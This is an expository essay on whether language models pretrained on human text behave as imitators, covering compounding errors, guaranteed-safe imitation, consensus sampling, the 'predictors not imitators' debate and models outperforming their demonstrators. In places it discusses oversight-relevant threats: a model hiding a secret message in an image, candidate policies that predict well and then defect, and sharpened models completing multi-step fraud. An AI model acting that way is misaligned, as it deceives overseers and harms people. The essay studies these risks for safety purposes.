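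The researchers then edited the models' chat histories so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy still dropped with a fully correct history, but by less, so the length of the text explained only part of the decline. Larger models were no less sensitive to their own errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity comes from training on next-token prediction. That is plausible, because a record full of wrong sums probably does continue with another wrong sum. If they are right, the model makes more errors because it is accurately imitating a record that contains them.

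Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't show this effect. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four steps in a single turn, while R1 managed over 100 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 over 2,100. Errors therefore do compound in language models, but generating one token at a time doesn't make this unavoidable.

Theoretical work suggests a more specific cause of compounding errors, which is that the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the log loss can avoid compounding entirely if the learner can represent that policy. Given enough demonstrations, the quality of a whole output, scored between 0 and 1, then approaches the demonstrator's however long the output is. The quadratic barrier still applies without such assumptions. Rohatgi and colleagues studied learners that can't represent the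 demonstrator, and suggest that a model of limited size trained on all the text on the internet may be one. Minimizing the log loss can then produce a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even though a much better model was available. They also proved that no training objective that adds up a penalty for each token can fully prevent this.

### What a guarantee requires

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a mathematical guarantee. It never stops learning, and it can hand any decision back to the human. At each step it does the following:

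1. It keeps a list of candidate policies, each weighted by how probable it is that this is the demonstrator's policy. Whenever the human acts, candidates that gave the action a high probability gain weight.
2. It selects the heaviest candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones, so a smaller α lets more of them in.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives it.
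4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. It uses the remainder as the probability of asking the human to act.

Suppose two selected candidates disagree about what a driver will do at a junction. One gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks the human with the remaining 0.3. If either candidate is the true one, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the human would. A candidate that predicts the human perfectly for years and then proposes something terrible can't make the imitator likely to do it, because the true candidate gives it a low probability. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researchers' post announcing the paper, presents this as a way to contain candidates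 that have goals of their own, but doesn't claim that eliminating them will be easy in practice.

In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million candidate policies. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which included a request. The imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

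The proof has several parts. The probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight that the true policy had at the start, that policy remains among the selected candidates forever. The last part concerns a bad event that would have had probability p over t steps if the human had acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains selected is at most

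t²s / [ ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12) and |A| is the number of possible actions. As p goes to zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound says nothing until p has several hundred zeros after the decimal point. The theorem proves that a guarantee of this kind is possible, but it doesn't provide a usable safety margin.

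Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence in the imitator-to-human order, the one that made the robot fail. They want this order because it heavily penalises anything that only the imitator would do. Their imitator doesn't have to copy the human's failures when it is uncertain, because it can query the human.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The demonstrator's true policy has to be on the list, but Cohen and colleagues admit that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. If the true policy isn't on the list, the weights can keep shifting between wrong candidates. Developers must also set α below w, which they can only estimate. The result about bad events also requires that the human and the environment behave the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. A person who steps in at the hundredth question without having seen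 the other 99, as in Yudkowsky's example, would violate this.

Pretraining has almost none of this. It usually produces one network, not a set of candidates whose disagreement could serve as a warning. The network learns from a fixed record, and the people who wrote it are unknown and can't be consulted. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the sampling program draws one anyway, and no probability is reserved for asking a human. The words "I don't know" get only the probability they had among people who wrote in similar contexts.

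Developers could add some of this caution after training by comparing several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes drawing an output from one of k models at random and computing the probability that each model assigns to it. If developers assume that s of the models are safe, the procedure accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. It draws again after each rejection and gives no answer after R rejections. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

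Suppose one of three models hides a secret message in a picture, which is the problem Taylor raised for adversarial training. If that model gives the picture a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the other two give it 10⁻³⁰, then with s = 2 the procedure accepts it about three times in ten billion. The method doesn't require anyone to model the demonstrator correctly, but the safe models must give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the procedure will often give no answer.

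## Is predicting human text a harder task than being a human?

In the failures described so far, the imitator knew less or could do less than the person it copied. Pretraining can also reward abilities that the person never had. Yudkowsky (2023) used this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue against calling language models imitators. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text couldn't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One commenter had heard this from skilled engineers at Google, who reasoned that the internet is only at human level.

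### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the web there is a list in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. With small numbers, a line might read "8633, 89, 97". Its author picked two primes and multiplied them. A predictor that has read only "8633" must find the factors to know that 89 comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage it.

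He makes the same point with hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string is quick, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. If a web page lists hashes, each followed by the original text, a predictor would have to reverse the function to predict each text, while the page's author only had to run it.

His other examples are more ordinary. A scientist writing the results section of a paper has already run the experiment, and a journalist already knows what happened, but a predictor has to work these things out from the preceding text. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a recent restatement of the argument, uses doctors' case histories, which are easy to write down but hard to predict. Writers may also spend hours revising a paragraph, while a model has to predict each token in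 a single pass through its layers.

In the last example, a person asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker could have said anything, but a predictor would need to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Yudkowsky didn't think that GPT models could do this, but he thought their training pushed them towards it.

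He treats mistakes the same way. A model trained on text containing errors learns to predict them, and he compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes without having to be as error-prone herself.

### How much of the loss can skill remove?

Some of these predictions are hard because they take a lot of computation, and others because the text so far doesn't contain the answer. The two parts of the average log loss, the fixed amount and the divergence, separate these cases. Let p(x) be the probability that writers continue with x, and q(x) the model's probability. For every x,

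−ln q(x) = −ln p(x) + ln( p(x) / q(x) )

and averaging both sides over what writers put gives

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) · ln p(x)

The fixed part, H(p), is the entropy of the writers' continuations, and no model can reduce it. In the earlier example of "door" and "gate", the entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.51, so the model's average loss is 1.20.

In the list of primes, the product determines the factors. If the author always puts the smaller one first, the factors have zero entropy, so all the loss on them is divergence, which a system that could factor would remove. The invented word is probably the opposite case. If nothing in the text narrows down what the speaker will say, the loss is entropy, and a more skilled predictor can't reduce it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the replies to Yudkowsky, comparing predicting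 someone's random errors to predicting lottery numbers. Yudkowsky lets his imagined predictor read the speaker's entire social media history, but that extra context can lower the entropy itself.

The formula also shows that a perfect predictor would be a model with no divergence. Given the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", such a model would continue it the way people who write such sentences do. Unless one of them had the solution, the continuation would most likely be wrong. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) uses this argument to dispute some people's expectation that perfect prediction would amount to superintelligence and that a user could get the solution from such a prompt.

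### Composing in the order of the page

The examples might suggest that predicting is hard and generating is easy. Yudkowsky comes close to saying so when he calls GPT training a much harder task than training a generative adversarial network, the kind of system behind Christiano's scheme with Hugh, Arthur and Eva. To fool an evaluator that checks hashes, a generator can pick a text, hash it and print the hash before the text. Taylor had warned of this gap between predicting and generating years earlier, when she compared adversarial training with retrodiction.

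A generator can use that shortcut only if it can choose the end of a line before writing the beginning. The person who wrote the list picked 89 and 97 before writing 8,633. A language model generating such a line has to produce the digits of 8,633 first. It can't choose the primes beforehand, because the sampling program makes each random choice only when it draws the next token. After that, the model has to factor the product to finish the line correctly. Generating this list faithfully therefore requires an ability to factor that the person who wrote it didn't need.

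Tom Shlomi, another commenter, generalised the point by noting that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a corpus listed the outputs of logic circuits before the inputs that produced them, a perfect predictor could solve any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Shlomi didn't expect a real GPT model to manage this, but he attributed that to the limits of architectures and training methods, not to the loss.

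A model that can write notes before its answer avoids the problem. It can choose two primes in its notes, multiply them, and then write the line in the printed order, which takes no more skill than the author had.

### Does training stop rewarding skill at the human level?

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes at least three claims, which drew very different replies. Hardly anyone disputed that the log loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. Kulveit called this clearly true, and Christiano expected GPT models to become much smarter than humans in the limit. A later reviewer also accepted this claim, but complained that the post's reasoning was invalid and that readers had voted for a famous author with a correct conclusion.

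Critics of this argument doubted that much could be learned from it about real models. One saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever predict so well, given realistic limits on size and training text. Kulveit argued that you can infer very little about what a system will do from the loss function it was trained on. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand people much. Training directs a model's limited capacity to wherever it reduces the loss most efficiently, so reversing a hash would be one of the last things a model learned.

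The log loss also counts every token equally. A commenter called Ward A gave the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing a model would ask for the next word, to see whether the model knows where Nairobi is, but the loss gives that word no more weight than "rainy" or "capital". Much of the skill a model gains by predicting better may therefore be in things nobody would think to test.

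These objections narrow the claim without refuting it. Pretraining can reward abilities that the people who wrote the training text lack. How far a given model develops such abilities, and whether it can write better text than those people did, are empirical questions.

### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human. This claim drew the sharpest criticism. Kulveit replied that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. His example was a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that detected the Higgs boson. To do that, a human brain needs a model that predicts the combined results of an enormous number of collisions.

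A critic in the replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called it a type error to compare the difficulty of predicting human text with that of being a human. With no limit on performance, predicting what a human retina will register is as hard as predicting the next word on the internet. Setting a level of performance for each task doesn't give a clear ranking either, because people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have failed at much of what an ordinary person's brain does.

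Christiano thought the claim "not totally meaningful". In his example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. GPT-4 was nowhere near perfect prediction, so we can infer little about it from the difficulty of perfect prediction. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

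Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract, with both done perfectly, and agreed that such a claim would be false. He said he had meant only to rebut the idea that a system trained on human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. The reviewers disagreed about whether the post supports this reading. One accused it of a motte-and-bailey, arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under criticism. The safer claim, that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task well, is true but only restates that there is no ceiling at the human level.

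### Would a good predictor think like a human?

Yudkowsky concluded from the difference in tasks that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do. He rejected the idea that a model is a general-purpose human simulator with a small extra part that decides whom to simulate. Predicting how a flint handaxe will chip mostly doesn't involve behaving like a handaxe, and it may be harder to work out exactly who is talking than to talk.

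Models use some of their ability to work out who wrote a text. janus, a pseudonymous researcher, gave the base version of GPT-4 the text of an online comment by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned about 92% probability to tokens that begin gwern's name. For a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, it assigned about 6% to the right name. Two comments are a small sample, and gwern is an easy case because so much of his writing is online, but few human readers could name a stranger from a single comment.

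The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge also pointed out that this conclusion should depend on whether the training task differs from the human one, not on whether it is harder. But a difference in task doesn't establish the conclusion either. Astral Codex Ten cites predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to predict better. If that theory is roughly right, the brain came to think as it does through training quite similar to a language model's.

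Kulveit expected limited resources to make models work like people in some cases and unlike them in others. If a child always forgets to carry when adding, the way to predict the child's answers with the least computation is to add without carrying, which is what the child does. In other cases, a model may find a method that takes less computation and that no person uses.

Christiano agreed that people should expect GPT models to think in ways very unlike humans, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. Measuring the loss can't settle this. He suggested comparing two ways of forecasting a news story. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning step by step towards the outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying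 steps that people worked out, and the steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do in people. He thought models would have little use for such steps in the limit, but that AI would transform the world well before then.

Models that reason in writing before they answer have since done far better on some tasks, as DeepSeek-R1 did when counting letters in "DEEPSEEK". This fits Christiano's suggestion that much of the ability comes from written steps. But reinforcement learning also shaped how these models reason, so their success doesn't show what prediction alone can do.

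### People against models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two contests that directly measured whether people or models are better at predicting text. Both used OpenWebText, a collection of text from the web.

In the first contest, 60 people read random passages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the real one. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

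Models aren't trained exactly to guess the most likely token, so the second contest estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is the log loss expressed as a number of choices. A perplexity of 6 means that the predictor is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The model in the "I locked the door." example has an average loss of 1.80, which is a perplexity of about 6.

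Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If y is the token that really came next and h(x) is a person's probability for x, then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ ( h(x) / h(y) )

because the person's probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the true one is "door". Someone who finds "car" half as likely as "door" and "gate" a quarter as likely must give "door" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

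To avoid asking about the entire vocabulary, Shlegeris and colleagues drew the rival tokens from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and corrected for how often it generated each one. In each of 1,640 comparisons, a participant saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, then said how confident they were in one of them. The 54 participants predicted the next token less well than GPT-2 small. When the researchers ran the same procedure on models whose true loss they knew, the estimates were off by up to about half a bit (0.35 nats), much less than the gap between people and models.

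Shlegeris and colleagues also examined an earlier estimate, from a 2020 presentation, that humans predicted text better than GPT-3. It put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The human figure came from asking people how human various sentences looked, fitting a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extending the curve far beyond them. The researchers didn't think it showed anything about how well people predict text.

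The researchers' contests favored the models in several ways. Tokens often don't match words, and the players hadn't studied how the models split text into tokens. In the first contest, the gap between humans and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, but they couldn't tell whether token boundaries were the reason. In the second, people could choose only 11 levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Log loss heavily penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, so part of the human score reflects trouble with probabilities rather than with language.

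People also have no particular reason to be good at predicting the next word. IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* reports a study in *Nature Neuroscience* which found that the brain sometimes stops making these predictions, especially where a new sentence or major phrase begins. Nai Ding, one of the researchers, thinks the brain instead uses the effort to compress what it has just heard into something easier to remember.

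None of this makes the result very doubtful, because the models that won these contests are now several years old and tiny by current standards.

### Models that predict too well

Cognitive scientists have since found the same gap in studies of reading. People read predictable words faster, so these researchers need to know how predictable each word is. Language models supply a probability for every word, and for some years the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities explained how long people spent on each word. But from about 2022, studies with larger models found that better predictors explained reading times less well.

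Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show both trends in one analysis. They took models that varied widely in size and amount of training, and measured how well each one's probabilities explained two sets of human reading times. In one set, people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article. In the other, researchers tracked people's eyes as they read newspaper editorials. In both sets, as the models got better at prediction, the fit first improved and then got worse.

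Researchers attribute differences between how models and human readers predict text to the models' memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model is likely to expect "Tupelo", while many readers never knew his birthplace or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion, some 150,000 times as many. Models also keep a perfect record of the text they are reading. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but human readers don't predict them nearly as well.

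Perfect recall may also explain why models have so little trouble with sentences that confuse people. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and most readers have to stop and start again. The models' probabilities predict only slight difficulty there, possibly because the models can keep track of both readings at once.

Several experiments support this explanation. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the mismatch is worse for larger models. Training on less text improves the fit to human reading times, and so does weakening a model's access to earlier words. Some training on biology or physics textbooks helps a model match readers who know the subject, but too much makes the match worse. Raising the temperature also helps, because it spreads the model's probability over more words. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary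 texts that weren't designed to test memory, and they propose experiments that would test it.

These studies compare models with readers, but a human imitator is supposed to match what a demonstrator writes. A model that expects "Tupelo" predicts less like the average reader and more like the writer, who knew where Elvis was born. The reading studies therefore support Yudkowsky's expectation that models process text differently from people, but they don't show that the text models produce is any less human.

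### From predicting text to producing it

People who are worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token can still write human text without effort, because anything they write is human text. Shlegeris and colleagues give one reason why being able to write text doesn't make someone good at predicting it. A predictor has to assign the right probability to every plausible next token, while a writer needs only one good continuation.

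A model can also predict each token far better than any person and still write text that a good judge could tell from a human's. If the divergence from human writers to a model averages 0.01 nats per token, the divergence to people's predictions must be more than 30 times larger, because people trailed the models by well over 0.35 nats per token. But divergence adds up across a text, so the model's reaches 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A judge who knew both distributions would then typically find a human text about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under the writers' distribution as under the model's.

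In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, an online exchange, dxu and habryka discussed whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. Habryka expected it to have many vastly superhuman abilities by then, such as remembering more facts than any person alive. But he also expected it to keep going off track, because the thinking recorded in human text reflects habits of avoiding what derails humans. When something else derails a model, the text contains no such habit for it to learn, so it makes the same mistake every time.

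Generated text can also understate a model's abilities. Like Yudkowsky's actress, a good predictor that continues a careless writer's text will get dates wrong about as often as the writer did, even if it could give the correct ones.

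## Can a model trained on human text outperform the people who wrote it?

The early proposals relied on an imitator's output staying within the range of human behaviour. A model can predict text far better than people do without breaking this assumption, because it can still write only what they would write. But a model trained purely by imitation, with no reward for doing well, can outperform everyone it learned from, most simply by leaving out their mistakes.

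### Leaving out mistakes

Suppose a model learns chess from the records of many players. In one position, each player independently picks the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. Pretraining teaches the model these proportions. At a sampling temperature of 1, it plays the right move 60% of the time, as the players do. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the right move's probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 · 0.01), or 90%. As the temperature approaches 0, this probability approaches 100%, because the right move is the most likely one.

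This amounts to a vote among the players. The right move wins if it gets more votes than any other move, even without a majority. If 20% of players chose the right move and the rest split evenly over 16 wrong moves, the model would always play the right move at a temperature near 0.

The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of players fall into a trap and 40% find the right move. The model is right 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% of the time at 0.5, and almost never at temperatures near 0.

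*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the same question for whole answers to problems in subjects like mathematics. Let P be the chance of a correct answer and α the strength of the sharpening, which for a single move is 1 divided by the temperature. The theory turns on a gap δ, the average log probability of the model's correct answers minus that of its incorrect ones. As α increases, P changes at the rate

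dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ

so sharpening helps when δ is positive and harms when it is negative. At α = 1, δ is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.79 for the scattered mistakes and ln 0.4 − ln 0.6 ≈ −0.41 for the trap.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with games from lichess.org, a free chess site. They trained three small language models to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. The three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. They never received a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

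The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded the highest ratings of the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed that rating at any temperature.

To find out where the gains came from, Zhang and colleagues compared the weakest model's moves at temperature 0.001 with the moves it would have made in the same positions at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder, each in a different way.

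The researchers think the third model failed because its data was less diverse. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500 data varied less than those in the other two sets. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models and from positions common enough to compare, which excludes most of the middlegame.

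Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator. If each of k players is equally likely to have supplied any given move, the imitator's average score is

R(imitator) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(playerᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(playerᵢ)

because an average can't exceed its largest member. At a low temperature, an imitator can beat even a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random. So this matters for a copy of one trusted operator too, which could do her work without her slips.

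In practice, text sampled at temperature 1 may already be less varied than human text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model's continuations varied less than those in its training data. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 matched the training data's variety but made the text worse.

The chess models outplayed the players they learned from but stayed within the human range, since many people play better than 1,500. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

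### Writers who know different things

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives five reasons why an imitator might do better than people: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Noise explains the chess result.

Specialisation works because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer to each question will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% over both fields. If the specialist writes 80% of the text in each field, a model that reproduces this mix of answers is right 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 30% = 78% of the time. The proof about temperature 1 doesn't apply because the two writers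 aren't equally likely to have written a given answer.

If the non-specialist wrote 80% of the text in each field, the model would be right only 42% of the time. Cunningham suggests this may happen with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these conditions with facts about fictional people and places that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The researchers simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

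They then gave the experts specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became nearly perfect as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The model did worse as the experts wrote more about other subjects. Abreu and colleagues argue that specialisation can work where voting fails. A misconception that most people share does less damage if the few who know better write most of the text on the subject.

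One model can therefore hold many specialists' knowledge. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that is equally competent on cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Hardly anyone could give all of its answers, although different people could give each one.

Interpolation goes further, since the model answers a question that none of its sources could. Suppose two guests know that a hotel room with breakfast and parking costs 150 euros. One also knows that it costs 130 without breakfast, and the other that it costs 140 without parking. Neither guest can work out the price of just the room, but a model trained on what both wrote can predict 120. Cunningham derives the same result in a linear model, where each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer.

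This is harder for real models. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required combining two facts from different experts, such as a person's birthplace and a fact about that place. A Llama model with a billion parameters had learned almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for shortcuts that don't combine facts. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. Some expert knew each fact it then needed, but no single expert could have reached the conclusion.

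### Patterns and judgements nobody wrote down

In Cunningham's account, priors are the assumptions a learner uses to get from observations to predictions. A model whose priors suit the subject better than people's do may learn a pattern that people recorded without noticing. For example, a model trained on astronomical records might pick up an unknown cycle in them. If asked "Where will Venus be on 16 June?", it would probably still give the accepted answer, because a person would. But it might complete the sentence "On 16 June Venus was observed to be" with the true position. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

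Tacit knowledge is what people use in their judgements but can't put into words. For example, many people can recognise a persuasive speech without being able to write one. A model that predicts their judgements well enough has captured that knowledge, and a program could use the model to search for the speech they would find most persuasive. Training the model to predict judgements is still imitation, but the search isn't, because it looks for the speech with the highest predicted score.

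How impressive it is to "beat humans" depends on the comparison. Cunningham distinguishes four standards:

- the average person's error
- the error of everyone's averaged answer
- the error of the best single person
- the error of whichever person does best on each question.

He thinks imitators can easily meet all but the last of these by reducing noise and combining expertise. To meet the last, they would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 and 2024 he found the evidence for superhuman performance unclear. Later systems have done much better on many tasks, but they also gained from reinforcement learning, so their results don't settle what imitation alone can do.

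### Sharpening a step and sharpening the whole

Lowering the temperature favours the most likely next token, which doesn't always lead to the most likely complete answer. Suppose 40% of solutions to a problem start with method A and all end the same way. The other 60% start with method B and are split evenly between four endings. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the next token and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model chooses A only 31% of the time, although A leads to the most common complete solution. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives A 0.16 / (0.16 + 4 · 0.0225), or 64%.

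*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximated this by repeatedly regenerating part of an answer and usually keeping the likelier version, without a reward or further training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% with ordinary sampling, 62.8% at a low temperature and 70.6% with this method. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the model solved 74.0%.

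*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that a low temperature raised the same base model's score on the mathematics problems from 39.0% to 63.1%, a similar final score from a lower start. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 28.6% to 31.4%. The paper also found that methods like Karan and Du's don't really sample from the sharpened distribution, and that a simpler search for likely answers did almost as well. Training the base model to match the sharpened distribution closely made its answers uselessly short, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities.

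These experiments show that a base model can often do much better than a typical sample of its output suggests, at least in subjects where its more likely answers tend to be right. They compare a model only with itself, so they leave open whether it can beat the people who wrote its training text.

### Human steps, inhuman wholes

If a game lasts 40 moves, a chess player who finds the right move 60% of the time would get all 40 right about once in 750 million games (0.6⁴⁰ ≈ 1.3 · 10⁻⁹). A model that always picks such players' most likely move gets all 40 right every time. Most of the players would have made any one of its moves, but none could play the whole game so reliably. The KL divergence KL(model ‖ human) is only 0.51 nats per move but 20.4 nats over the game.

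Speed has a similar effect. If 10,000 copies of a careful clerk each read letters ten times as fast as she does, they can do about 50 years of her work in an hour. She might reasonably open one suspicious letter, but the copies could open everyone's mail.

Playing chess without blunders doesn't contradict Christiano's early claim that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", because the claim was mainly about conduct and a trusted player would gladly play without blunders. A low temperature can even improve conduct. If an operator acts dishonestly in 1% of cases, a copy run at temperature 0.5 would do so in about 0.01%.

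But the argument also needs a reason to think that safe steps add up to a safe whole. A perfect copy of one person at temperature 1 provides one, because it carries out any long plan exactly as often as she would in the same circumstances. Sharpening removes that reason, because a sharpened copy can complete a plan far more often than she would. Suppose a fraud takes 40 small steps, and at each one 60% of people would go on while the rest would make a mistake or have second thoughts. Almost nobody would finish, but a model that always takes the most likely step would. Voting therefore removes a safeguard that people's unreliability sometimes provides.

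Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that avoids this. It never takes an action on its own more often than its demonstrator would, as long as the demonstrator's true policy stays among its candidates. That rule forbids raising a probability from 60% to 100%, so developers can't have both this guarantee and the full benefit of voting.

If the demonstrator is one trusted operator who would behave well even with the system's accuracy, breadth and speed, the early argument still holds, though its wording is wrong. The copy does things she couldn't do, but it does nothing she would object to. The argument then requires much more trust in her than the original wording suggests, and someone has to check the copy's plans as well as its individual steps.

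The problem is more serious when a model learns from many demonstrators, because its overall behaviour may not match that of any one person. For example, a locksmith might explain how a certain lock works, a neighbour might mention when the family is away, and a thief might describe what sells quickly. A model trained on all three could plan a burglary that none of them could have planned alone.

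## What changes when the model imitates all web authors instead of one trusted operator?

The early proposals relied on the good character of a trusted operator. Nobody plays that part for a model pretrained on web text.

| | Trusted operator | Authors of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Who the demonstrator is | One known person or a small group | Millions of people, mostly unidentified |
| Who chose them | The developers | Nobody, though developers filter the documents |
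| Whether they knew about the AI | Yes, they demonstrated the task for it | Mostly not, since they were writing for other people |
| What situation they were in | The one in which the system will work, or close to it | Whatever they were doing when they wrote, most of which the text leaves out |
| Who answers for their conduct | The operator and the developers who chose her | Each author for their own words, and nobody for the mixture |

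The right-hand column has exceptions. janus, the pseudonymous researcher who tested GPT-4 on gwern's comments, wrote *Simulators* (2022) partly so that GPT models could refer to its ideas. But most people who posted recipes or complained about airlines online weren't demonstrating anything to a machine.

If an operator does something strange, developers can ask her why, and they can stop using her demonstrations if they dislike the answer. Developers can't question the unknown author of an old forum post, and even if they could, one post rarely accounts for what the model does.

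### Guessing who is writing

Different people would continue the same page differently, so a model that predicts web text well has to estimate what kind of person is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the best possible prediction as a mixture over authors. With a finite number of author types a, it is

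P(next | text) = Σₐ P(next | text, a) · P(a | text)

For each type of author, the formula multiplies the chance that such an author is writing by the chance that they would continue the text this way. Kang and colleagues integrate over hidden states, which include the author's emotions, beliefs and goals, so one person in two moods counts as two states.

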